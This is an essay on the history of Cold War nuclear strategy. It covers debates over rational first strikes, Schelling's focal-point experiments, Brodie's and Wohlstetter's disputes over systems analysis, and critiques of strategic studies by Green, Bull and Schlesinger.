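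Eisenhower's record gives Snyder some support. In the spring of 1953, Field recounts, a committee under the retired general James Doolittle recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk nuclear war. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States consider "deliberately precipitating war". Eisenhower, who unlike these advisers would have had to order the war, turned down both ideas, and that fall he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. But one president's caution is weak evidence of how Goldwater would have behaved.

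Green had noticed a less reassuring remark by Eisenhower, who had recently said that he favored using atomic bombs in Korea if China did not agree to a truce. To Green this showed how a step can look rational in the short run while a series of such steps leads to disaster. He saw the same pattern in the American decision to build forces for a clear first-strike advantage, since the Soviet Union's next logical step would be a new weapon to cancel it. If he was right, making governments more rational would not necessarily make them safer.

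### Whether a rational government would strike first

Field goes further, arguing that fully rational governments would have fought a nuclear war if they were also "self-regarding", caring only about their own material interests. Von Neumann came to the same conclusion and recommended acting on it. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow," he argued, "I say why not today?" He saw the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma that might be played only once.

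Deterrence requires each side to refrain from striking first and to retaliate if struck. Field argues that a self-regarding government would do neither. He imagines an American submarine commander who receives the order to fire after Soviet missiles have destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. Firing would kill thirty million people and save no one, and there would be no later round in which a reputation for toughness could help. If Soviet leaders expected the commander to see this, the threat of retaliation would not frighten them. Strategists had accepted part of this reasoning since the 1950s. Kroon (2022) recalls in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that they conceded a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but thought that threatening one could still be rational.

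Ellsberg's comparison of striking with waiting shows when a selfish government would attack, once it includes the chance of retaliation. The numbers here are invented. Count peace as 0, a surprise attack that goes unanswered as a gain of 1, and devastation as a loss of 99, whether it comes as a first blow or in retaliation. Let *r* be the probability that the victim retaliates, and *q* the probability that the enemy will attack if the government waits. The average payoffs are

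striking: (1 − *r*) − 99*r* = 1 − 100*r*

waiting: −99*q*.

Striking is better when

*r* < 0.01 + 0.99*q*.

The government in effect compares the risk of retaliation if it strikes with the risk of being attacked if it waits. If it sees no chance of being attacked, a chance of retaliation above 1 percent is enough to make it wait. If it sees a 10 percent chance of being attacked, the chance of retaliation must be above about 11 percent.

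Field is therefore right about a world in which each side is certain that the other is rational and self-regarding, because *r* is then zero. But if a selfish government does not expect an attack, it needs only a little doubt about the other side to hold back. Two governments can each have such doubts without contradiction, so Field's objection to mutual deterrence is too strong. He argues that it requires each side to believe that it is rational and its enemy is not, which he calls "objectively impossible".

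A government can also arrange its retaliation in advance, so that it does not depend on a decision made after an attack. The American war plan that took effect in April 1961 was so rigid that Field calls it essentially a doomsday machine. Its defenders thought the rigidity made it a better deterrent, but it also made a false alarm more dangerous. Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately choose all-out war can still create a crisis that might get out of control, and the enemy has to take that risk into account. *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) examines several attempts to explain stable deterrence without giving up rationality, including Schelling's idea and threats that are certain to be carried out.

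Anger may also help make threats credible. *Credible Threats* (2025) models a player who threatens to punish another even though doing so would leave him worse off. If he thinks the other player believed the threat and went ahead anyway, he is more frustrated than he would otherwise be and may then prefer to punish, so making a threat can itself help make it credible.

Some deterrence theorists accept part of Field's criticism. *Reconciling rationality with deterrence* calls the classical theory logically inconsistent and offers a replacement that assumes rational behavior throughout. Others reply that the nuclear standoff was a game of Chicken, not a prisoner's dilemma. Field answers that von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union, not to intimidate it. As *Perfect Deterrence Theory* points out, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in Chicken either, so changing the game would not explain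 the peace.

The result does change if both sides have weapons that would survive an attack, and leaders who might use them. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, argues that such weapons and the first arms limitation treaty had removed "any trace of a Prisoner's Dilemma" from the standoff. Amadae still argues that game theory helped push the United States toward preparing to win a nuclear war, which President Carter made official policy in 1980. But Amadae also traces that policy to James Schlesinger, an earlier secretary of defense, so it is hard to tell how much difference the theory made.

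Field attributes the peace to human inhibitions against striking first, which he thinks are partly biological. His main evidence comes from 1961, when the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles and the two countries were in a crisis over Berlin. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, drew up a plan for a surprise attack on the Soviet missiles and estimated that five to thirteen million Americans might die in Soviet retaliation. The Kennedy administration did not adopt it. That September, Schelling ran war games for officials at Camp David and could not provoke either team into using nuclear weapons.

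But the prospect of five million deaths would make a selfish government hesitate too. The years before 1949 are a better test, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to reply with. Public figures including Bertrand Russell and the physicist Leo Szilard called for preventive war in those years, but President Truman did not start one. Truman's restraint fits Field's explanation, although the Soviet army could have replied by invading Western Europe, so fear may also have played a part.

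### Dividing a hundred dollars

Schelling agreed that theorists could not work out how people behave in conflicts by deduction alone, and he called game theory "badly underdeveloped from the experimental side". For *The Strategy of Conflict* he tried a series of puzzles on what he described as an unscientific sample of respondents. The players could not communicate, and in most puzzles they won only if their answers matched. These are some of Schelling's results.

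| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails; both win if they match | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Divide $100 into piles A and B; each player gets $100 if the divisions match | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Claim a share of $100; neither gets anything if the claims exceed $100 | $50 | 36 of 40 |
| Match on heads ($3 for A, $2 for B) or on tails ($2 for A, $3 for B) | Heads | 31 of 44 |
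| Three players put the letters A, B and C in the same order; the player whose letter comes first wins most | A, B, C | 33 of 40 |

In another puzzle, two commanders had to send troops to occupy land on a map, and would clash if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen players on each side chose the river as their boundary. The other 15 players drew 14 different lines.

Schelling concluded that focal points often work even when they favor one player. He argued that governments at war might find them too, but only in limits that differ in kind from the alternatives. "No gas" is a clearer limit than "some gas", which may be why neither side used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Similarly, an enemy can recognize a decision to use no atomic weapons much more easily than a decision to use only small ones.

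Green replied that the puzzles lacked almost everything that made the Cold War dangerous. The stakes were tiny or imaginary, the players were not enemies, and any threats were unreal. The players also shared so much culture that their minds had met "long before Schelling put them in a laboratory". Green added that many of the games contained no real conflict, but his description of the experiment confused two versions of it. The players have no conflict over the two piles, since both get $100 if they match, whereas in the version with claims on a single $100, every dollar one player gets is a dollar the other cannot have.

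Schelling's own figures give Green some support. Pairing the players at random produces a match about 76 percent of the time in the plain game of heads or tails, but only 58 percent when one side prefers tails. In the second case, the A players earn $1.66 on average and the B players $1.25, which is what the B players would have earned if everyone had tossed a coin. The samples are small, but even a conflict over one dollar seems to have made agreement harder, and the side that gave way seems to have gained nothing by doing so.

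Schelling did not deny that culture mattered. He wrote that what stands out depends on "who the people are", and noted that his respondents might have chosen Grand Central Station because they lived in New Haven. He also wrote that his analysis gave "no new strong sense of probability" that governments would find limits. He said the limits that had held in Korea and the absence of gas in the Second World War were more persuasive than everything else in the chapter.

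The Korean War is better evidence than the puzzles because the two sides were real enemies with little culture in common. Field, drawing on Schelling's later work, notes that the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and that the other side did not attack American bases in Japan. Chinese bombers always landed in North Korea before they attacked. Schelling's ideas fared worse in Vietnam. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who used them to plan the bombing of North Vietnam, asked Schelling what the bombing should make the North do and how anyone would know it had worked, and neither man had an answer. The campaign seems to have hardened the North's resolve.

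Green also cited experiments that pointed the other way. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of players run rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) describes a version in which each player had one truck and earned more by delivering goods faster. Each truck could take a long road of its own or a short one with a single-lane stretch, where the two could meet head-on. The players did best by taking turns. In some versions, one or both players controlled a gate that could block the other's truck on the short road.

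*The Face of Bargaining* reports that the gates made it harder for pairs to agree. Pairs had the most difficulty when both players could threaten each other, and somewhat less when only one could. Only the pairs in which neither player could threaten the other earned as much as the game allowed.

Green asked why anyone should believe Schelling's experiments and not the trucking experiments. Both sets of results can be true. Schelling's players mostly wanted to agree and had no means of hurting each other, whereas a gate gave a frustrated player in the trucking game an alternative to agreeing. Nuclear powers resemble the pairs with two gates, which counts against the expectation that threats will produce cooperation. But Green's complaints about small stakes and a shared culture apply to the trucking experiments as much as to Schelling's. Taken literally, the trucking results also imply that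 one superpower should give up its weapons while the other keeps them, since one gate did less harm than two, but few people would accept that conclusion on the strength of a laboratory game.

### Who counts as an expert

Green thought such thin evidence persuaded people because it came from experts. In his view, the theorists had chosen deterrence first and then described their choice in scientific language, which did not justify it. The main questions were how many weapons were enough, whether to prepare to strike first and whether shelters would help. He wrote that any competent intellectual could understand these questions, apart from the classified facts. By treating them as technical, the theorists discouraged citizens from taking part and made it easier to dismiss alternatives such as disarmament.

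The strategists' friends did sometimes talk this way. In 1963, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* described many participants in the debate as "long on words and short on knowledge". A former member of the National Security Council staff wrote in The New York Review of Books that most professors at the universities' defense institutes also consulted for the Defense Department and similar agencies, at $50 to $100 a day. This financial interest is a reason to check the professors' arguments carefully, but it does not show that any of those arguments is wrong.

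Green found a better example in Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author, who wrote that it was in America's interest for the Soviet Union to have a retaliatory force that no attack could destroy, and that game theory could give a "rigorous proof" of this. A plain argument for the same conclusion is that a government whose weapons are safe from attack has less reason to fire them in a hurry. Mentioning a proof adds nothing to that argument, and it may stop readers who don't know the mathematics from objecting.

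But Morgenstern's conclusion also counts against Green's claim that the theorists merely served the powerful. In the early 1960s the Air Force was asking for enough missiles to destroy the Soviet forces in a first strike, so it cannot have welcomed his view that those forces ought to be safe. Ellsberg, too, had used his formula to argue against a plan to put American missiles in Europe.

The theorists had also considered disarmament. Green's own notes list Schelling's 1961 study, *The Stability of Total Disarmament*. Green complained that Schelling's later work treated the idea with disdain, which is a different charge from leaving it out. He also thought that J. David Singer, who favored disarmament, made a better case against it than for it when he tried to argue in the theorists' terms. Green blamed the terms, but a reader less sure of disarmament could conclude instead that the case for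 it was weak.

Schelling could say that his examples only illustrated the theory, and he called his puzzles "artificial, but they illustrate the point". Green objected that the theorists' examples always seemed to favor the policies they already supported. He cited Schelling's own preface, where Schelling wrote that his essays mixed pure and applied research, that the two had never been separate in his thinking, and that practical problems had supplied almost all his motivation. The preface supports Green's account of why Schelling wrote the book, but it does not affect the reasoning about burned bridges or secret ballots, which anyone can check whatever they think of the Cold War.

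Green set aside the classified facts in a few words, but readers could not check them, and this secrecy kept outsiders away from questions such as the danger to the bombers more effectively than mathematics did. However intelligent or confident, a citizen who wanted to dispute that danger in 1959 needed the figures from Wohlstetter's secret basing study.

Academia did not exclude Green. *Deadly Logic* (1966) was a publication of a national security program at Ohio State University's Mershon Center, and a New York publisher reissued it two years later. In 1969 the *American Political Science Review* reviewed it together with *Megamurder*, a book on nuclear war by the Canadian general E. L. M. Burns.

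## Brodie's loss of faith in quantified strategy

Unlike Green, who attacked the profession from outside, Bernard Brodie had helped to found it. By his own account, he published the first analytical paper on the military implications of nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1945, and he worked at RAND from the early 1950s until 1966. In the 1970s he complained that strategists had put too much trust in economics and calculation, although in 1949 he had urged them to learn from economists.

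### Economics as a model

In "Strategy as a Science" (1949; reprinted in Mahnken and Maiolo 2008), Brodie complained that officers relied on "principles of war" too vague to guide anyone. The Canadian chiefs of staff, for instance, called for a "balanced" use of forces and a "judicious" use of resources, but did not explain how to recognize either. Such slogans could also do real damage. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Admiral William Halsey obeyed the maxim "Don't divide the fleet" and took ninety ships to chase sixteen weaker Japanese ones, leaving other urgent tasks undone.

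Brodie thought economists had a better tool in marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit of something. He proposed calling a force balanced when the last addition to each part was about equally useful.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bomber group and an aircraft carrier cost the same and a country can afford six units. The first bomber group can destroy 10 targets, and each further group adds 8, 6, 4, 2 and then 0. The first carrier can destroy 7, and each further carrier adds 5, 3 and then 1. Six bomber groups would destroy 30 targets, and three of each would destroy 39. The best choice is four bomber groups and two carriers, which would destroy 40. Replacing the fourth bomber group with a third carrier would lose 4 targets and gain 3, and replacing the second carrier with a fifth bomber group would lose 5 and gain 2.

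The Navy had made a mistake of this kind before Pearl Harbor. It stopped adding antiaircraft guns to its battleships once they had enough to cover each quarter of the area around the ship. More than a year after the attack, it accepted that another gun was still worth more than much of the other equipment on deck.

Even in 1949, Brodie saw limits to the method. He wrote that "balance" meant little without a prediction of the war to be fought, and in the example a different enemy would change every number. He also wrote that security matters only because it protects other things people value, and that the right size for a defense budget depends mostly on questions outside a soldier's expertise. Economics could help a country get the most from its bombers and carriers once the country had decided what to use them for.

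Mahnken and Maiolo credit the essay with setting the agenda for much early work on nuclear strategy, including its preoccupation with game theory and systems analysis. Brodie himself soon sounded more cautious, telling naval officers in his 1959 lecture *Strategy As An Art and A Science* that there were "no easy answers".

### McNamara's advisers

Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961 and brought several RAND analysts into the Pentagon. One of his consultants, the political scientist William Kaufmann, published an admiring book, *The McNamara Strategy*. In a review of the book, Brodie (1965) said that McNamara and some of his subordinates perhaps trusted cost-effectiveness analysis too much. But he called this criticism "marginal, not basic", and added that most senior officers recognized the method's usefulness even when its conclusions pained them.

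Brodie disputed the strategy, above all its emphasis on building up conventional forces. He traced it to a small, close-knit group that had formed at RAND around Albert Wohlstetter and included Kaufmann, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven. Enthoven now ran systems analysis at the Pentagon, and Brodie did not doubt his skill. But Brodie suspected that McNamara had recruited the group because he liked their kind of analysis, and had also picked up from them a philosophy of war that "actually has nothing at all to do with systems analysis".

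Kaufmann had built most of the book from McNamara's speeches and papers, and Brodie reasonably wondered how many of the words were originally Kaufmann's own. Li (2016) reports that Kaufmann, who served under seven defense secretaries, called himself a "ghost-writer" and had considerable freedom in drafting their speeches and memos. Readers who thought that McNamara had independently confirmed Kaufmann's views may have been reading Kaufmann's own words.

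Brodie's distinction between the method and the philosophy is the most useful part of the review. Correctly showing that one missile does the same job as another for half the price does not make an analyst a better judge of when to fight. A secretary of defense who has seen an adviser proved right about missiles may easily forget this when the same adviser gives advice about Berlin.

### How many divisions for Europe

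McNamara wanted the United States and its NATO allies to be able to resist a Soviet attack without immediately using nuclear weapons. The United States raised its number of combat-ready divisions from 11 to 16. Kaufmann wrote that McNamara now had a reserve of about ten, which could handle a "Korean-sized engagement" with several divisions to spare. Brodie did not dispute the arithmetic, but he replied that Americans had considered Korea a war, and a nasty one, and were not eager for another.

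Systems analysts could help with part of this problem, for instance by checking whether the enemy's army was as large as people feared. In 1962 a new estimate of Soviet ground strength made matching the Soviet army seem feasible for NATO, and McNamara renewed his campaign for more troops. Brodie's "nothing at all" was a little too strong, because careful counting had affected the policy.

But Brodie found the reasoning odd, because the Soviet Union had been reducing its ground forces since the late 1950s and the Americans were in effect citing the reduction as a reason to increase theirs. The new estimate showed that NATO could afford to match the Soviet army, but it did not show that NATO needed to.

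Kaufmann complained that critics of the buildup would not say how many troops they considered enough. Brodie answered that its supporters had not given a number either. On January 30, 1963, McNamara implied in a statement to Congress that NATO should be able to contain almost any non-nuclear attack. About three weeks later he told senators that the forces were meant to deter only "certain low-scale forms" of aggression. The first aim would require a much larger army than the second, and no one could choose between them by calculating costs. Brodie offered no figure in his review, though he could reasonably say that the people asking for more money should give one first.

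He also asked what the extra troops would have achieved in past crises. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, it was hard to see what the United States would have done differently with ten or even twenty more divisions. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some people credited the Soviet retreat to American conventional superiority in the Caribbean. But McNamara himself told Congress that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had withdrawn his missiles because he faced the full military power of the United States, including its nuclear weapons.

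The central disagreement was about how Soviet leaders would interpret the buildup. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the Soviet Union will attack Western Europe with conventional forces in the next ten years, and that half of such attacks would lead to nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war by this route is then

0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

If more divisions reduce the chance of escalation from a half to a fifth, and nothing else changes, the risk falls to

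0.05 × 0.2 = 1%.

Wohlstetter's group often argued that a conventional buildup would not weaken the nuclear threat, which corresponds to this second case. Brodie feared that it would. If Soviet leaders concluded that the United States was reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and the chance of an attack rose to 12.5 percent, the risk would be

0.125 × 0.2 = 2.5%,

and the extra divisions would have bought no reduction in it. These numbers are invented too, but the price of a division is the same in both cases, and so is the cheapest way to equip one. Brodie and the group disagreed about Soviet leaders.

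Wohlstetter did have reasons for wanting conventional forces. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, he discussed tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield. Supporters thought they would help the defender, because an attacker has to concentrate troops, which makes them a good target. Wohlstetter replied that a nuclear weapon is itself a concentration of force, so an attacker could use it to destroy the defending army by surprise and win before the defender's allies had time to mobilize. He thought most Western supporters were imagining an attacker who did not use these weapons, and he noted that the Soviets seemed to assume in their exercises that the defender would not use them.

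Like Schelling, Wohlstetter cited Korea as a war that had stayed conventional, and he doubted that a nuclear war would stay small. This strong argument exposes a weakness in Brodie's position. But Wohlstetter presented it as reasoning and conjecture rather than the result of a study, so it also supports Brodie's claim that the group's philosophy had not come from systems analysis.

Brodie thought the group had misjudged the allies as well. Western Europeans saw little threat of a Soviet attack and believed that nuclear deterrence had worked very well, so they saw no reason to extend conscription or raise their military budgets. They might have been wrong, but even with good cost estimates, a plan that needed their soldiers could not work without their agreement.

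### A nuclear footnote about Vietnam

Brodie's own alternative relied heavily on nuclear threats. In his 1965 review, he suggested that it might be "the sheerest folly" to fight another war on the scale of Korea without using tactical nuclear weapons, or without having threatened to use them in time to prevent the war. He developed the idea in a short book, *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1966). The journalist Ronald Steel attacked it in The New York Review of Books in April 1967.

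According to Steel, Brodie blamed the conventional buildup for the crises over Berlin and Cuba, because it had led Khrushchev to think he could push the Americans around. Brodie wanted NATO to be ready to use tactical nuclear weapons sooner than a Soviet attacker would expect. But he admitted that it was hard to see what the Soviet Union would gain by trying to conquer Western Europe. Steel asked why NATO needed to be readier to use nuclear weapons against an enemy with so little reason to attack. He also doubted that the plan would reassure the allies, since carrying it out would devastate most of Europe.

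Brodie made a worse claim in a footnote on Vietnam, where he wrote that an "imaginative use of special types of nuclear weapons" earlier in the war might have gone far toward defeating the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. Steel first took this for a joke, then concluded that Brodie meant it. The guerrillas were lightly armed peasants in a poor country, and Steel saw the war as largely a civil one. Even a rough estimate of how many villagers such weapons would kill for each guerrilla should have made Brodie reconsider.

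Brodie had accused McNamara's advisers of misunderstanding the Soviet Union, but he now misunderstood a guerrilla war at least as badly, even though he used no mathematics. In the same review, Steel criticized Schelling for thinking that bombing could force North Vietnam to give in. Brodie and Schelling had both underestimated the politics of Vietnam, so economics was not the only source of their errors.

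### Wohlstetter's letter to Michael Howard

Many of the strategists attended the Institute for Strategic Studies' 10th annual conference in Oxford in September 1968. Michael Howard, a British military historian, presented a history of their work called "The Classical Strategists" to a committee that Wohlstetter chaired, and Brodie spoke to another committee about technology. In November, Wohlstetter sent Howard a letter of about thirty pages disputing parts of that history. Zarate and Sokolski print an expanded version of the letter.

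Wohlstetter argued that Brodie's early work, though insightful, had missed the main problem of the 1950s. Brodie and the economist Jacob Viner had reasoned in 1945 and 1946 that atomic bombs were so scarce and powerful that countries would aim them at cities. If so, an attacker would gain little from surprise, since a country that had lost its cities could still destroy the enemy's. Brodie's main worries about the retaliatory force were that it might depend on ruined cities for supplies and that enemy troops might seize its bases. Some scientists had suggested privately that atomic bombs could prevent retaliation without an invasion. Brodie doubted this, pointing out that thousands of tons of bombs had failed to put the German V-1 and V-2 launching sites permanently out of action.

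RAND's study of bomber bases reached a different conclusion because the team knew where the bombers were. Most of the bases in the United States were in the South and West, where good weather helped training. They were outside the radar network, which protected the cities and factories of the Northeast. Some held about 120 unsheltered bombers and tankers. Maintenance crews normally had many of the aircraft partly dismantled, so few could have left in the first six hours after a warning. The bombs were mostly at other sites. The team calculated that 30 bombs could do crippling damage, which nobody could have worked out from diplomatic history. At the time, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400.

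Wohlstetter supported his case with a passage from Blackett, his old opponent. In a wartime paper on aircraft hunting submarines, Blackett had listed 21 variables that affected the result, from the weather to crew fatigue, and called it "clearly absurd" to solve such a problem without data. Wohlstetter pointed out that nuclear retaliation involved many more variables.

But systems analysis had not been enough by itself. Wohlstetter wrote that RAND's earlier studies had the same "tunnel vision" as the generals and the professors. They had matched American bombers against Soviet defenses, and Soviet bombers against American defenses, but none had examined an attack designed to destroy the American bombers on the ground. The base study succeeded partly because its team considered such an attack.

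Howard accepted some of this. Before publishing his paper, he added a sentence saying that Brodie had not dealt with the vulnerability of retaliatory forces. Brodie remembered it differently, and wrote in 1978 that his 1946 essay had called for extraordinary measures to help those forces survive a surprise attack. Both accounts are partly right, because Brodie had seen early that the force must survive, but Wohlstetter's team showed that the actual force probably would not.

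The letter also shows that Brodie separated ends from means too sharply. An analyst who discovers that a country's bombers could not strike back has done more than compare prices, because the discovery may change what that country's government dares to do. But Wohlstetter also quoted a 1956 RAND report in which he, Rowen and Fred Hoffman had written that the bombers' weakness did not mean an attack was imminent, since that was "a matter of Soviet intention rather than Soviet capability".

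### Brodie's later complaints

Brodie next criticized the strategists' education. In the fall of 1971 the journal *Foreign Policy* published "What RAND Hath Wrought", in which Colin Gray, a younger British scholar, criticized the civilian strategists. Brodie followed it with an article in the same journal, "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?". He thought men trained in economics and systems analysis knew too little diplomatic and military history and had too little feeling for politics.

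The men he had named in 1965 do not fit this explanation very well. Kaufmann was a political scientist, yet he fully shared the group's views. Wohlstetter described himself as a mathematical logician, and his collaborators included engineers. Gray was not simply hostile to quantitative work, either. In a passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, he wrote that Wohlstetter had "all but invented" a military approach to the security of nuclear forces, and that few other strategists had done anything as important.

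*War and Politics* (1973) made a broader case. Zellen (2015), in *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, reports that it was Brodie's favorite among his books and that it appeared as the American commitment in Vietnam was collapsing. By then Brodie was devoted to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who held that war makes sense only as a means to a political purpose. The opening chapter took its title from a question associated with the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, *De quoi s'agit-il?*, or "What is it all about?" An analyst could compare ways of bombing North Vietnam for years without asking what the bombing was for. If the United States could not achieve its aims in Vietnam without sacrificing more than they were worth, choosing the most efficient bomber would only have made a mistaken policy less expensive.

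In *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* (1978), Brodie recalled that strategists had commonly believed an enemy would be bound to attack if it saw a way to destroy the United States without suffering much in return. He doubted this, and said he could never accept that the nuclear balance had been, or could be, "delicate". He thought leaders were too reluctant to run enormous risks or to do what everyone would detest, and that Wohlstetter had not described any motive strong enough to overcome that reluctance. He considered an attack without a preceding crisis too unlikely to be worth spending much money to prevent.

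His evidence was that no such attack had happened in modern times, at least between countries not already in a crisis. This is only partly reassuring, because nearly all of the record predates nuclear weapons. A crisis does not guarantee a useful warning either. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian and Albert's wife, showed in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor that American officials had received many signs of the Japanese attack but failed to pick them out from a mass of irrelevant information. Brodie acknowledged part of this difficulty when he wrote that commanders reacting to an ambiguous warning must launch their bombers neither too late nor too early.

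Brodie still used numbers to argue that American land-based missiles did not need an expensive defensive system. These missiles carried only about 23 percent of the country's strategic warheads. A Soviet attack that destroyed all of them would not destroy the other 77 percent, which were on submarines and bombers. He thought that two or three hundred of the land-based missiles would probably survive anyway, even against Soviet missiles much more accurate than those of 1978. The margin was so large that his conclusion did not depend on exact figures. But the figures described the forces of 1978, so they could not show that the balance had been safe in the mid-1950s, when the bombers were crowded onto a few bases.

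By the end of his life, Brodie despaired of nuclear strategy because he thought a nuclear war could never serve a political purpose. Wohlstetter would not have disputed that, but he thought governments could still use nuclear weapons for political purposes without fighting a nuclear war, so it was worth studying how to protect and control the weapons.

### Rivalry

Brodie had personal reasons to resent Wohlstetter's group. McNamara gave Wohlstetter a Distinguished Service Award in February 1965, and Brodie mentioned the "glowing citation" in his review, dated the following month. He wrote that the group had cut itself off from most of its RAND colleagues. He also remarked that most people try to influence their own government, and "as likely as not envy those who succeed". Wohlstetter could be harsh with opponents. Howard, who had worked with Brodie on a translation of Clausewitz, later recalled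 that when Wohlstetter pursued an adversary there was sometimes "a distinct whiff of burning in the air".

The dates make envy a poor explanation for the change in Brodie's views, though it may account for some of his sharper remarks. He published an article against the emphasis on conventional forces in May 1963, almost two years before the award. In March 1965, when he had good reason to be jealous, he still dismissed overconfidence in cost-effectiveness analysis as a marginal fault and called the members of the group "brilliant men". His broad attack on the strategists' training came six years later, after the long failure in Vietnam had given him a better reason than envy.

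At least one economist, Thomas Schelling, still respected Brodie. After Brodie died in 1978, Schelling ranked him first among the founders of their profession, both "in time and in distinction", in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND* (1979).

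## The general defense of strategic studies and the attempt to test deterrence on history

Three years before Brodie's article in *Foreign Policy*, the international relations scholar Hedley Bull answered the strategists' critics as a group in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). He noted that critics had questioned the strategists' methods, their usefulness to society and even their integrity. He dismissed some attacks as too "scurrilous" to deserve a reply, but accepted that others raised important issues.

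Bull also separated complaints about a particular strategist or technique from complaints about the whole profession. Critics often moved from one to the other. Kahn's table of deaths and recovery times is a good reason to distrust his estimates of recovery, but it has no bearing on Ellsberg's critical risk. The lack of any nuclear war to study was a problem for every strategist.

The charges about methods and usefulness matter more than those about integrity, and Wohlstetter and James Schlesinger, then an economist at RAND, wrote about them at length.

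### Designing against an opponent

In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1968) called his kind of work "opposed-systems design" because people used "systems analysis" for too many other things. A telephone company must plan for storms and earthquakes, but a defense analyst must plan for a hostile government that studies those plans and looks for a way around them. The analyst therefore has to examine many possible conflicts, work out how each side would respond to the other, and estimate how long a design will last before new weapons defeat it. The best studies looked ahead about fifteen years at most.

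Wohlstetter repeated that this kind of work made little or no use of game theory, and guessed that games played a much larger part in academic journals such as Rapoport's *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

He also replied to people who thought nobody could analyze a war that had never happened. He argued that some nuclear attacks are easier to analyze than the ordinary battles armies have fought for centuries. If 50 or 100 accurate missiles explode without warning on ten airfields full of unprotected bombers, a few measurable quantities determine the result. A ground battle depends on terrain, training and morale, which vary from one hill to the next.

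The standard model of such battles came from the British engineer F. W. Lanchester. It assumes that each side loses forces at a rate proportional to the size of the enemy's:

dX/dt = −*a*Y

dY/dt = −*b*X.

Here X and Y are the sizes of the two forces, *a* is the rate at which one unit of Y destroys units of X, and *b* is the rate at which one unit of X destroys units of Y. The quantity *b*X² − *a*Y² stays constant throughout the battle, so the sides fight to a draw when *b*X² = *a*Y². If a force is outnumbered four to one, each of its units would have to be 16 times as effective as an enemy unit for it to draw.

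Israel faced roughly those odds in the air in 1967, if one counts all the Arab air forces opposing it. It won within six days, after destroying most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Lanchester's equations would have been a poor guide because they describe two forces that keep shooting at each other. A study of how parked aircraft fare in a surprise attack would have been more useful, which supports Wohlstetter's point.

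Wohlstetter used the same reasoning to show that France's first nuclear bombers, on about ten bases, had no significant chance of surviving a well-aimed Soviet strike. As with the American bases, this did not show that anyone would launch such a strike, and he acknowledged that his analysis was not a complete account of the French force.

Wohlstetter was closer to the critics on goals. Green had complained that deterrence theory assumed that a government has a single consistent set of goals. Wohlstetter agreed that no government does, and that even individuals do not rank all their possible choices. He thought an analyst should accept a government's objectives only provisionally, since a study may show that one objective conflicts with another or is not worth what it would take to achieve. He conceded that no government would welcome a recommendation that it be violently overthrown, but noted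 that revolutionaries could use the same methods.

When numbers were uncertain, Wohlstetter recommended making the assumptions that most favored the option the analyst expected to reject. If a plan costs twice as much as its rival even when the analyst assumes that its fuel will be cheap and its losses light, more realistic figures can only widen the gap. This is a good answer to the charge that analysts choose their assumptions to get the result they want, but it works only when the gap is large. Wohlstetter thought large gaps were common because big organizations are slow to react to new technology.

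Wohlstetter's best example of research correcting a formal theory concerned a model by Kenneth Boulding, Rapoport's colleague. Boulding assumed that a country's military strength falls steadily with distance from home. Wohlstetter reported that the United States, 8,500 miles away, could carry four times as much to the border of Thailand and Laos as China could from 450 miles. Supply was limited mainly by the ports, roads and railways near the fighting, not by the long journey. These figures refute Boulding's assumption about supplies, but they do not show that the United States would win a war there. In neighboring Vietnam, it was well supplied and still failed.

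### How politics bends analysis

Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, thought the usual defense of systems analysis was almost a tautology, because it defined systems analysis as thinking rigorously about costs and gains, which of course helps. He wanted to know what happens to an analysis inside a government.

The analyst starts with bad data. Agencies know that information gives them power, so they hide some of it and release much of the rest in distorted form. The analyst can usually express costs in dollars but has no such measure for many benefits, so comparing the two may turn into a search for the cheapest option.

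Schlesinger thought the most damaging bias comes from sincere belief, so more honest or more capable staff would not solve the problem. Officials pick the data that support their position, and their superiors look closely only at conclusions they dislike. This can distort a decision without anyone lying. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 studies favor a new bomber and 50 oppose it, and ten on each side contain serious errors. A general who wants the bomber checks only the opposing studies and throws out the ten bad ones. That leaves 50 studies in favor and 40 against, with all the remaining serious errors in the studies that favor the bomber.

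Schlesinger warned that the agencies with the weakest cases were often the best at using the new quantitative tools. Politicians had their own reasons to resist honest estimates, since the easiest way to start a program is to announce it before anyone has added up the cost. A 1956 law required five-year cost estimates for new programs, but the government ignored it.

He thought officials often already knew how to save money and lacked only the political means to do it. He told the story of a farmer who turned down a technique for raising output because he was already farming only "half as well as I know how to". In such cases an analysis adds no knowledge, but it may help an official overcome opposition.

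Green had worried that experts would use their authority to silence citizens, whereas Schlesinger described officials who use experts. That problem is at least as damaging to the claim of scientific rigor, because it can happen even when every analyst is competent and honest. Schlesinger still admired what McNamara's team had achieved at the Pentagon, which he credited partly to years of earlier work on defense data.

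### Counting successes and failures

Neither paper tested whether deterrence works. In 1963, the political scientist Bruce Russett had already looked for an answer in 17 cases from past crises, and more detailed histories followed in the 1970s.

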